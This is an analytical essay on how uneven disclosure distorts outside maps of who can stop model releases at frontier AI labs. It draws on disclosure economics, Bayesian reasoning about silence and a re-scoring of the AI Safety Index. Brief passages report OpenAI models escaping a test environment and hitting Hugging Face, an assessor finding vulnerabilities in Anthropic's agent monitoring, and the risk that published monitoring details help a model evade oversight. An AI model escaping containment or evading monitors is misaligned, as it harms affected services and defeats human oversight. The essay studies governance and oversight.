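# How opacity biases public maps of frontier AI lab governance

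## What a public map of AI lab governance is and where its evidence comes from

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds AI models at or near the limit of current capability. It tests its own models for dangerous abilities and decides what protections they need and when to release them. A governance map uses public evidence to describe who in or around the company makes those safety decisions, who checks them and who can stop them. It often draws on scorecards that grade companies' safety practices and on tallies of reported incidents. All of this depends on what companies publish and what leaks, lawsuits and accidents reveal. How much becomes public varies between companies and between kinds of decision within a company, which biases the map in ways an analyst can partly predict.

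*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that every AI company should say publicly who can stop a model from being sold or used inside the company. People who can only recommend a delay or voice a concern don't count. The paper separates technical control, meaning whether anyone can in fact monitor and shut down the system, from institutional control, meaning whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do it. A governance map covers institutional control. The paper proposes that each company publish its own map, showing who holds each power to stop a model, who can override that person, and which body must be told of the override. In October 2026 it still described the first laboratory to do this as a future prospect, so for now outsiders mostly have to draw the map themselves.

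### Control links

Safety engineers already have a way to draw such a map. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) teach a method of hazard analysis that starts from a diagram of a *control structure*. A controller is a person, body or device that gives commands, called control actions, and receives feedback, the information from which it forms its beliefs about what is going on. In their aviation example, air traffic control instructs the flight crew, the crew commands the aircraft's automation, and the automation operates the physical systems, with feedback returning along the way. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up, so a higher position means more authority. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the same method to AI, including failures that begin in governance and organisational structure.

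A governance map is a diagram of control links. Each link consists of a body, what it can order or block, and the information it gets back.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, has an appendix on decision-making with enough detail to draw a small one. In the second version of the document the links are roughly these:

- The research team (the framework just has "we") builds and tests the model. It sends up a report on what the model can do and, if the model is capable enough to need safeguards, another on whether they work.
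- The Safety Advisory Group reads the reports. It can ask for more testing, recommend deployment, or recommend different conditions or stronger safeguards. It cannot block anything.
- The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, gets the group's recommendation, makes the final go or no-go decision, and accepts whatever risk remains. Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair.
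- The board of directors is at the top. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision.

On paper, the chief executive or a designee makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. The advisory group does not decide, and OpenAI states that leadership can act without the group's participation so that it has no power to "filibuster". The same process covers some internal use, since the policy's examples of covered deployments include significant agents that the company deploys only internally, if they represent a substantial increase in capability.

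Drawing the links tends to expose weak spots. Leveson and Thomas mention controllers who give orders without the feedback they need, and feedback that goes to someone who can't act on it. Both occur here to a small degree. The group that reads the test evidence most closely can only make recommendations. The board can reverse a decision, but the reports it can require come from the same leadership that made the decision, and the appendix has no line running directly from the advisory group to the board, though there may be one in practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard, recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's override, a precise criticism that was possible because OpenAI had published the clause. It also criticizes Google DeepMind for leaving unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of the executives.

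A link on a diagram shows only that somebody designed a channel, not that anyone uses it. Leveson and Thomas warn that a control structure "does not assume obedience", since people may ignore a command and feedback may arrive late or wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". It therefore makes sense to record separately, for each link, what the company has written and whether anyone has seen the link work. OpenAI undertakes to document its advisory group's decisions and reasoning, so material for the second entry ought to exist. Employees may request a summary of the test results and recommendations, but the public may not.

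Links also need dates. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was revising its framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to classify the company's new model, Astra, as having critical cybersecurity capability. A map that refers to "OpenAI's framework" without giving the version and date will become inaccurate without readers noticing.

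*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) provides a small but direct test of how much a published document leaves out. The researchers tried to draw the control structure around one entry in a Dutch city's public register of algorithms, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The register was fairly detailed, covering the datasets, the caseworkers' discretion, the complaints procedure and the relevant law. The researchers then ran interviews, surveys and mapping workshops with eight people from the city's staff, civil society groups and the ombudsmen who mediate citizens' complaints. The participants identified hazards that the researchers could not have found from the register alone, including wrongful decisions that a citizen has no way to contest. The study covers only one tool in one city, but that city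 was trying to be transparent about a system that applies written rules. A private company's own account of its frontier models probably leaves out at least as much.

### Who chooses what outsiders see

Most of the evidence in a typical map comes from documents that companies write about themselves, namely safety frameworks like OpenAI's and system cards. A system card is published alongside a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published frameworks. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Companies choose the topics, wording and timing of these documents. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), they disclose less about risks than about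 capabilities, since good capability results help to sell the product, and they often list their safeguards without disclosing how well these work.

Even a frank company statement can omit who made a decision. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. This pause is directly relevant to a map of who can stop work at a lab, especially because it applied to internal work. But the announcement uses "we" throughout and mentions neither the advisory group nor the chief executive, so a map can record the pause but not who ordered it.

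Mandated filings shift part of the choice to legislators, who set the headings. The company still writes the text underneath. California's Senate Bill 53, as METR quotes it, obliges large frontier developers to publish a framework and to describe, for instance, how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May around the requirements of that law and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company also explained that its older framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. The legal document is thus a selection from a larger body of practice, and its headings follow the statutes. A mapper who reads only the filing gets the part of the company's governance that lawmakers thought to ask about. (Whether such duties reach internal use depends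 on how each law defines deployment.)

Litigation gives the company less control over what becomes public. The opposing side decides what to demand, a judge decides what to unseal, and a settlement can end the case before much comes out. The evidence that does come out concerns the dispute, which may have little to do with release decisions. Bargaining with state officials works in a similar way. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that has followed OpenAI's restructuring, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured when they allowed it. The one the group considers most important requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions. This requirement belongs on the map as a constraint on the board, but it is there because two officials had leverage over one company at one moment. A rival that never needed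 their permission would have no matching entry, however its directors make these decisions.

What the public learns from journalism and former staff depends on what sources choose to tell and what editors choose to print. People who have fallen out with a company have more reason to talk than people who are content there. Their accounts can reveal things that no company would volunteer, but they are often hard for outsiders to verify. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and the company's reply that the team remains. A map showing who now prepares the reports for the advisory group should include both versions. Public resignations are weaker evidence than they look. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he said that the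 laboratories were racing toward self-improving systems and "gambling with our lives". That is a serious judgement from someone who had worked at two of them, but it does little to show who signs off on what.

Outside assessors see more, on terms they negotiate with the company. Most have tested models through an external interface, which tells them very little about the organisation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a newer arrangement in which assessors work inside the company with access like an employee's. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident, but they could not query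 the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

The assessors at both companies reported what they could see, and each company had a large say in what that was. Charnock and colleagues list options for how much to publish, from nothing, to a statement that a review took place, to a detailed report. They propose giving the company a narrow right to redact sensitive details, while the assessor keeps editorial control and flags any redaction that matters to the conclusions. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting assessments of this kind. If these are continuous and the reports detailed, they could become a mapper's best route to evidence, but the two engagements of 2026 were short and narrow.

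The last group is the parties harmed by an incident. They hold their own logs and can publish without the developer's permission, though they have to consider their own customers and lawyers. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) lists the victims as the AI company Hugging Face and four other, unnamed services. A victim can establish what hit it and when, but usually not who at the developer approved the test.

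### Opacity and the four distortions

Opacity is the degree to which facts about a company's governance do not reach outsiders. The company may withhold a fact, may never have written it down, or may never have been asked about it.

Opacity is greatest around internal deployment, a company's use of its own AI models in its own work, often before or without public release. Definitions differ on whether publicly released models count. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) limit the term to systems that a company makes available exclusively to itself. Charnock and colleagues use the term "internal AI use" for any use of AI models in a developer's own research, development and operations, which includes its engineers' use of a model that is also on sale. The broader definition is more useful for mapping, because who may turn on a model for internal work, and with what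 permissions, matters whether or not the model is also on sale. Stix and colleagues acknowledged a significant information gap about how companies structure such use. There has been some progress since then. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external release, with its own testing and monitoring.

Uneven opacity distorts a governance map in four ways:

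1. Companies that publish more look better governed, because a scorer can give credit only for practices that someone has made public.
2. Companies that search harder for their own faults and disclose what they find look more fault-ridden.
3. Crises crowd out routine decisions, the ordinary approvals, delays, refusals and revisions that cause no public event, so the map shows how a company behaves in an emergency.
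4. Decisions about internal deployment hardly appear at all, because a company can take them without a launch, a customer or a published report to mark the moment.

Publishing more raises a company's scores, but it also raises its count of known faults. Suppose two companies have the same controls and the same faults, but one publishes its whole framework and every incident its staff find, while the other publishes very little. The open company gets the better grade, because scorers give credit only for what a framework states. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, a framework that doesn't mention who owns each risk gets 0% on that item, whatever the company does in practice. But the open company also gets the longer entry in any list of incidents. Which company looks better overall depends on how many faults the open one found, how much credit the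 scorers gave its framework, and how the person drawing the map weighs grades against incidents. An analyst therefore can't correct the map by raising or lowering every open company's rating by a set amount, and has to work out the net bias for each company.

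## Working out what a company's silence means

Companies have published nothing on many of the questions that someone drawing a governance map has to answer. Before coding any of these silences as a yes or a no, an analyst should write down the observation process, the steps by which a fact inside a company becomes public evidence. Something occurs, somebody detects it, the company or someone else discloses it, and the analyst picks it up. As a formula:

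expected public record = occurrences × chance of detection × chance of disclosure × chance of pick-up

Each chance applies only to the faults or practices that passed the previous step. A fault counts as detected if staff or a monitoring system noticed it. A practice, such as a review before release, counts as detected roughly when somebody has written it up in a form the company could publish.

Suppose two companies each have the same 40 safety practices. At the first, staff have written up 90% of them, the company publishes 70% of those, and the analyst finds 95% of what it publishes, so about 24 practices reach the map. At the second, the figures are 50%, 40% and 80%, and about 6 reach the map. No single gap between the companies is enormous, but the percentages multiply. As a result, the first company looks almost four times as well governed as the second.

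The analyst controls only the last factor. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* asked companies to submit reports on their own practices. Its team had to gather the evidence itself for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI. AI agents helped with the search, and people checked each item. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, but the scores alone don't show whether those companies are more open or whether outsiders miss things that a company's own staff would have pointed to.

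An analyst who treats the available evidence as typical of everything inside a company commits selection bias. The size of the error depends on why the rest is missing. Suppose a company carries out 100 pre-release reviews, and 20 find serious problems. If it publishes half of all its reviews regardless of the result, the public sees about 40 clean reviews and 10 that found problems, so an analyst gets the right problem rate, 20%. If it publishes half the clean reviews but only a tenth of those that found problems, the public sees 40 and 2, and the rate appears to be about 5%.

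In that last case the evidence is missing not at random, meaning that its absence depends on what the analyst wants to know. Reading the 42 published reviews more closely won't help, because the analyst can't tell from them how many troubled ones the company held back. Gaps that depend on something visible are easier to deal with. If small companies publish less because they have fewer staff to write things up, an analyst can compare small companies with each other.

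### Why silence ought to be bad news

According to an old argument in economics, none of this should matter, because companies with good news will publish it and everyone can assume the worst about the rest. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with boxes of apples. Buyers know only that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, while the seller knows the exact number. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and got a better price. By the same reasoning, a seller who says "at least six" has exactly six. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, even with no competitors.

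Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, goes through the steps with students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent ones average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better to reveal theirs. Once they do, the silent average falls to 2.45 and another group has a reason to reveal. The silence unravels until only the worst student has nothing to gain by revealing. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a version of the result for a salesman and a buyer, and describes the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism".

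If this worked for frontier developers, their governance would be easy to map. A company whose safety reviewers can block a release would say so, and one whose reviewers can only delay a release would say that, to avoid being mistaken for a company with no reviewers. Only companies with nothing to report would stay silent, so an analyst could code every silence as an absence, as scorecards in effect do when they give silence no credit. Vague language would also be easy to interpret. If a company wrote in its framework that it "may" consult outside experts, an analyst could conclude that it had no firm commitment to do so.

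The argument needs several things to be true:

- Telling buyers costs the seller next to nothing, and so does checking the claim afterwards.
- The seller can keep quiet or be vague, but can't lie.
- Buyers know that the seller has the information.
- Buyers reason their way to the sceptical conclusion, and the seller loses by it.

Milgrom also assumes that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." An outsider can't verify that statement from an AI company.

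Claims about a release review are harder to check than a count of apples, because very few people outside the company can watch the review. Grossman's example of an uncheckable claim is a doctor who says he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. A company that calls its review process rigorous is in much the same position. A company with a poor process can use the same word, so one with a good process gains little by using it.

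Grossman's answer for facts that are hard to verify is a warranty, a promise tied to something that buyers can observe later. An AI company could promise, for instance, to publish an outside assessor's verdict within a month of every release, and anyone could check whether it met the deadline. Refusing to make this promise would be somewhat more informative than silence about the details of the review, because the company could make the promise without revealing those details.

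### What speaking costs an AI company

Disclosure often does cost something, and this is enough to stop the unravelling partway. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, looks back on a line of models, beginning with his own from 1983, in which managers publish favourable information and withhold unfavourable information even though investors know perfectly well that they do this. The cut-off falls where a company is indifferent between speaking and keeping quiet:

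value at the cut-off − cost of disclosure = average value of the companies that stay silent

Suppose outsiders would value a company's governance anywhere from 0 to 100 if they knew the truth, with every value equally likely, and disclosure costs 10 points. The cut-off is then 20, with companies above it disclosing and those below it staying silent. A company worth exactly 20 nets 10 by disclosing, and if it stays silent outsiders assign it the average of everyone from 0 to 20, which is also 10. If disclosure costs 30, the cut-off is 60. At a cost of 50 or more nobody discloses, so silence carries no information. When the cost is small, most companies still disclose. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) makes the general point that a cost prevents unravelling only if it is large enough to offset the benefits of disclosure. An analyst therefore needs some idea of how much it would cost a company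 to reveal each kind of fact.

Verrecchia considers revealing trade secrets the most compelling cost of disclosure. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows. Much of what belongs on a governance map isn't proprietary in this sense. A rival gains very little by learning that the chief executive makes the final release decision, and OpenAI has published this. A rival would gain more from the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, because they show how far a company has progressed.

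*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and can warn the public. A warning lets defenders patch their systems, which the laboratory also wants because an accident would hurt the whole industry. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may take the warning as a sign that it is falling behind and speed up its own research. This hurts an advanced laboratory more because it has a bigger lead to lose.

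For example, suppose a warning is worth 4.6 to the laboratory, and the rival speeds up after half of all warnings, which is a loss of 6 for an advanced laboratory and 2 for a less advanced one. The effort of preparing the warning is a further loss, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 12. The advanced laboratory speaks only if this further loss is below 1.6, which happens 13% of the time, and the less advanced one only if it is below 3.6, which happens 30% of the time. If 60% of the laboratories holding such evidence are advanced, then advanced laboratories make up only 40% of those that speak and 65% of those that stay silent.

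A laboratory's silence here is a weak sign that it is further ahead, so the evidence is not missing at random, which should worry anyone mapping governance from public records. The model also suggests that when a confidential channel exists, advanced laboratories split their reports between public and confidential channels, so a laboratory that has published no warning may have given one in private. These claims are all theoretical. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and Ding acknowledges that public records can't establish whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

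Security is a second reason to keep quiet, and often a good one. A detailed account of how a company monitors its internal AI agents could help an attacker or a misbehaving model evade that monitoring. Charnock and colleagues propose a narrow right of redaction for outside assessments, which would cover such details. Security seems a much weaker reason for not saying whether anyone has the authority to shut an agent down when the monitor raises an alarm.

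Legal risk can lead a company to disclose either less or more. Regulators and plaintiffs can hold a company to a procedure it has published, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the procedure vague or unpublished. But Smith notes that managers may fear litigation if they don't disclose news promptly, and may want a reputation for being forthcoming. He reports that the standard models can't explain how often managers volunteer bad news. If a company worries about being sued or about its reputation for candour, an analyst who relies on those models will probably overestimate how much it conceals its faults.

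### When there may be nothing to disclose

Costs don't explain every silence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts whose release wouldn't harm the business. As Verrecchia and Smith present his answer, outsiders often can't tell whether a manager has any information, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for those with no news.

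Suppose values again range evenly from 0 to 100 and one company in ten has nothing to disclose. By Smith's formula, the others stay silent if their value is below 24. If half of all companies have nothing to disclose, the cut-off rises to 41, so a company that does have something to disclose is more likely to withhold it.

An AI company may be silent for innocent reasons, such as not having run a test or not having written up a practice. Its engineers may routinely hold back a release until one particular colleague is satisfied. That is a real check, but the company has no document to publish, and a sentence about it in a blog post would convince few people. Smith mentions that the same model covers managers who know something but can't convey it credibly. A law that requires companies to describe a practice removes some of this doubt, at least for the topics it lists.

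Smith's advice on choosing between the explanations applies well to AI labs. When a company clearly has the information, the drawbacks of disclosure are the more likely reason for its silence. For example, OpenAI certainly knows who ordered its August pause on work with Astra. Dye's explanation fits better when disclosure would have few drawbacks and it is unclear whether there is anything to disclose, such as whether a company has ever rehearsed an emergency shutdown.

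The 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a rough idea of how often companies disclose information when asked. That year its team began asking companies to file reports, and companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. The average score the year before was 37, so perhaps a quarter of the earlier silences concerned information that companies were willing to disclose, though this fraction is very approximate because the two editions covered somewhat different companies. The new information didn't always show that a practice existed. Several companies used the reports to clarify that they did not use human labour to create training data.

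Disclosure also depends on the audience being suspicious of silence, and real audiences are less suspicious than Milgrom's buyer. Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021) reports an experiment in which senders disclosed favourable information to receivers and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld information. Where audiences are this unsuspicious, a middling company can stay silent without much penalty, so the silent companies include middling ones as well as bad ones.

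AI companies seem to face an audience of this kind. The 2025 transparency index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and all five landed in the middle. The index attributes this to big companies wanting to avoid a very low score but having little incentive to earn a very high one. Under full unravelling, they would have kept disclosing until they had nothing good left to report.

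Limited attention has a similar effect. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer can then infer only that the unreported facts are no more favourable than the least favourable one reported. Similarly, a company may well have a safety practice that its two-page summary omits, though that practice is probably less flattering than the ones included.

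### How much a silence should change the estimate

Textbooks have traditionally treated it as a fallacy to argue that something doesn't exist because nobody has produced evidence of it. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) defends some versions of the argument as legitimate reasoning about probabilities, and regards the textbook examples as weak rather than unsound. Madsen and Yousefi extend this to people who fail to deny an unflattering claim, where the meaning of the silence depends on the source's motives. For a governance map, the argument's strength depends mainly on how likely the company would have been to speak if it had something to report.

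In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 50 have a certain review step, and none of the others claim to have it. If 60% of the companies with the step disclose it, 30 announce it and 20 stay silent. The 50 companies without the step are also silent, so 20 of the 70 silent companies, or 29%, have it. If only 10% of the companies with the step disclose it, 45 of the 95 silent companies, or 47%, have it.

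Silence from an open company is therefore much better evidence of absence than silence from a closed one, which barely changes the analyst's initial estimate of 50%.

The odds that a silent company has the step are the starting odds multiplied by the chance that a company with the step would have kept quiet. For example, even odds times 0.4 gives 0.4 to 1, or 29%. The table shows the chance that the step exists at a silent company for different starting points and disclosure rates.

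| Share of companies that have the step | 10% of them disclose it | 60% disclose it | 90% disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 47% | 29% | 9% |
| 80% | 78% | 62% | 29% |

How common a practice is matters as much as how often the companies that have it disclose it. If nearly every company has a practice, even a fairly open company that never mentions it probably has it too.

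The public record alone doesn't show the starting share. In the example with 60% disclosure, 30 companies in 100 announce the step. But 30 would also announce it if all 100 had it and 30% disclosed it, and then every silent company would have it too. METR's finding that nine of twelve published frameworks set conditions for halting deployment has the same limitation. If the frameworks are accurate, at least nine of the twelve companies have such conditions.

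Allowing for false claims changes little about what can be inferred from silence. If 5% of the companies without the step claimed to have it, then at the 60% disclosure rate the chance that a silent company has the step would be 30% instead of 29%. False claims matter more for interpreting the companies that speak, since about one claim in thirteen would be false.

### Estimating a company's disclosure rate

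An analyst can't estimate a company's disclosure rate from the silence they are trying to interpret, so they have to use comparable items. The most convenient are questions that must have an answer, because a missing answer can't mean there was nothing to disclose. For example, somebody approved every model the company has released, and somebody decided when testing was complete. An analyst can ask the same few questions about each of the company's last ten releases and count how many answers they find in its own documents.

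The analyst can also use facts that emerged by another route, such as a lawsuit, an outside assessment or a report by the victim of an incident, and check whether the company had already published each one. If it had published 12 out of 20, the estimated publication rate is 60%. With such a small sample, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. If the analyst starts from even odds that the company has a review step, the chance that it has one despite not mentioning it could then be anywhere from 38% down to 18%.

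The items used to estimate a disclosure rate need to resemble the missing item. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that training data and computing power were among the topics on which companies were most opaque, so a rate based on those topics would probably be too low for a question about who approves a release. Computing power does show why silence should not be read as absence. AI21 Labs published figures for its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, and the omission does not suggest that it stopped using electricity.

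A company's reputation for openness is only a rough guide to what it discloses on any single item. Anthropic earned disclosure credit on nearly every indicator that OpenAI did, plus others, but OpenAI did better on two: its AI bug bounty and its data retention and deletion policy. Disclosure rates also go out of date. OpenAI's total score fell by 14 points between 2024 and 2025 and Meta's fell by 29, although the index's new indicators may explain part of the change.

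All these estimates assume that the company is as likely to disclose the missing item as the items in the sample, so they fail if it hides things selectively. Suppose 100 of 200 companies have a review step. At 50 of these, the step has worked smoothly, and 40 of them publish it. At the other 50, executives have overruled the reviewers, and only 5 publish it. An analyst whose sample contains only smooth cases will estimate a disclosure rate of 80% and conclude that a silent company has a 17% chance of having the step. The actual figure is 35%, because 55 of the 155 silent companies have it. The analyst has also missed the most important fact about the step, that executives have overruled the reviewers at 45 of those 55 companies.

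A sample drawn from leaks and lawsuits contains a disproportionate number of facts that the company wanted to hide, so it will underestimate how often the company discloses ordinary practices. It helps to calculate one disclosure rate from routine questions and another from leaks and lawsuits. If a company answers 70% of routine questions about its releases but had published only 10% of what later came out in court, it is probably hiding information selectively, and no single rate will accurately describe its disclosure.

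The analyst then has to decide which group the missing item belongs to, and often can't. Asking the company directly may help, particularly if every company on the map gets the same question in the same words, since companies with an unremarkable answer have little reason to refuse. If the company still doesn't answer and the two rates lead to different conclusions, the analyst should code the practice as "unknown" and record both results for use in the bounds on the company's score.

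## Scoring governance when some companies publish more than others

An analyst can code a practice as "unknown", but anyone who grades companies has to decide how to score missing information. If it earns no credit, a company can raise its grade just by publishing more. The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, is a good case to study because the institute publishes its method and domain grades in detail.

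### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The institute produced the grades in four steps:

1. Its staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Most of the evidence came from documents that the companies had published, and the rest from benchmarks, news reports and outside research.
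2. In April they emailed every company a 35-question survey on matters that companies seldom publish. Almost half of the questions concern whistleblowing policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.
3. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decided which ones mattered most.
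4. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades into domain scores, and the six domain scores into an overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33. The five companies that answered the survey averaged 1.83, a C-, and the four that didn't averaged 0.58, an F.

The companies that answered may be better run. Companies with a safety team and a written framework have more to report and people who can fill in the survey. But the companies that didn't answer may have many of the same practices, and the reviewers had no evidence of them. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and the averages can't show how much each contributes. Answering the survey also directly raises a company's score slightly, because it is one of the ten indicators under information sharing.

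xAI shows how hard it is to separate the two. It had answered the survey for the previous edition but not for this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers had less evidence than before. They also had substantive complaints, including reports that people had used its Grok model to generate sexual images of minors, which no survey answer would have offset.

The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell apart "poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation". Because it can't verify official reports independently, it assumes they are truthful. It also chose indicators for which public evidence reveals differences between companies, so it left out some important ones, such as how much each company spends on protecting its models from theft.

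Missing evidence matters most for a governance map in the governance and accountability domain. Three of the domain's four indicators concern whistleblowing. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies. Meta and Google DeepMind have shared details in the survey or published something related, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. These four companies have the best grades in the domain, from B down to D+, and every other company has a D- or an F. For the companies with the lowest grades, the reviewers mostly had to grade an absence of evidence, and they disagreed about how. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

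### Taking out the domain that rewards openness

One correction is to drop the information sharing domain and see whether the ranking changes. The institute doesn't publish exact domain scores, but anyone can convert the letter grades back into numbers and average them.

| Company | Answered survey | Published score | Average of six letter grades | Average without information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
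| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.40 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.98 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.80 |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Z.ai | Yes | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The top four keep their order. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud swap places, but they also swap when all six letter grades are used, so the change comes from rounding. (The institute seems to round down. OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in the grade table because a C+ starts at 2.3, though the text calls it a C+.) The gap between the companies that answered the survey and those that didn't barely changes, from 1.27 points to 1.26.

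So the domain named after openness is not what puts the open companies on top. If openness still flatters them, the remaining bias must lie in the evidence for the other five domains, several of which reward publication directly:

- The safety frameworks domain grades published frameworks. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have none.
- One risk assessment indicator covers how transparently a company describes its methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities during tests.
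- Two existential safety indicators cover whether a company publishes safety research and a credible strategy for extreme risks.
- One governance indicator covers how much of the whistleblowing system is public.

Dropping the information-sharing domain also removes some measures that have little to do with openness, such as a company's lobbying on AI safety laws and whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

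A better check is a domain where outsiders can collect much of the evidence without the company's help. Current harms comes closest, since outside research groups maintain the benchmarks used for four of its nine indicators. Going by the letter grades, the companies that answered the survey average 1.82 in this domain and the others 0.60, almost exactly the same as in the overall scores. If the first group led only because reviewers knew more about them, their lead should have been smaller here.

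This is some evidence that the companies that answered really are better, but I would not rely on it heavily with only nine companies. The domain also measures how models behave and what harm they do, which is only loosely related to who can stop a release. Meta, fourth overall, is joint sixth in this domain, behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, partly because reviewers marked it down for its record on child safety. Its fourth place overall therefore depends on the domains where documents count for more.

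### Scores that move while practice stays the same

In its Summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute listed ways for companies to improve their future scores "with relatively modest effort". It advised four of the seven companies it then covered (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) to publish a full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done.

Suppose one of these companies already had a good policy on its internal website. Posting it publicly would earn the company credit for transparency and give reviewers a text whose quality they could grade, but it would not change employees' protection. If this raised the governance grade by a third of a letter, or 0.3 points, the overall score would rise by 0.05. In the 2026 ranking, that would be enough to reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart, but not that of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are 0.27 apart.

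Following the advice doesn't guarantee a better grade. Anthropic had published its policy by Summer 2026, yet its governance grade fell from an A- to a B. The two grades aren't directly comparable, because the panel had changed and the institute had moved lobbying out of the governance domain, so we can't tell from them how publication alone affected the grade.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* provides cleaner evidence. Its team scored 13 companies, sent each one its draft scores and then scored them again. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 of the 100 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19. A few of the score changes came from the team applying its criteria more consistently, but nearly all were responses to what the companies had written. The companies had changed only what they told the scorers,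 not how they built or released models. The higher scores are legitimate in an index of transparency, but in an index of safety they would look like an improvement in safety.

### An index of disclosure alone

The transparency index measures only whether a company has disclosed something, as readers can tell from its name. In 2025, IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Readers can accept these scores without concluding that IBM makes the best release decisions.

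The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Among the six companies that the team has scored every year, Meta and OpenAI were first and second in 2023 and are now last and second-last. The index shows that Meta released less information about Llama 4 than about Llama 2, for which it published a technical report. It contains no evidence that governance at Meta collapsed, but a governance map that treated these scores as measures of practice would show a collapse.

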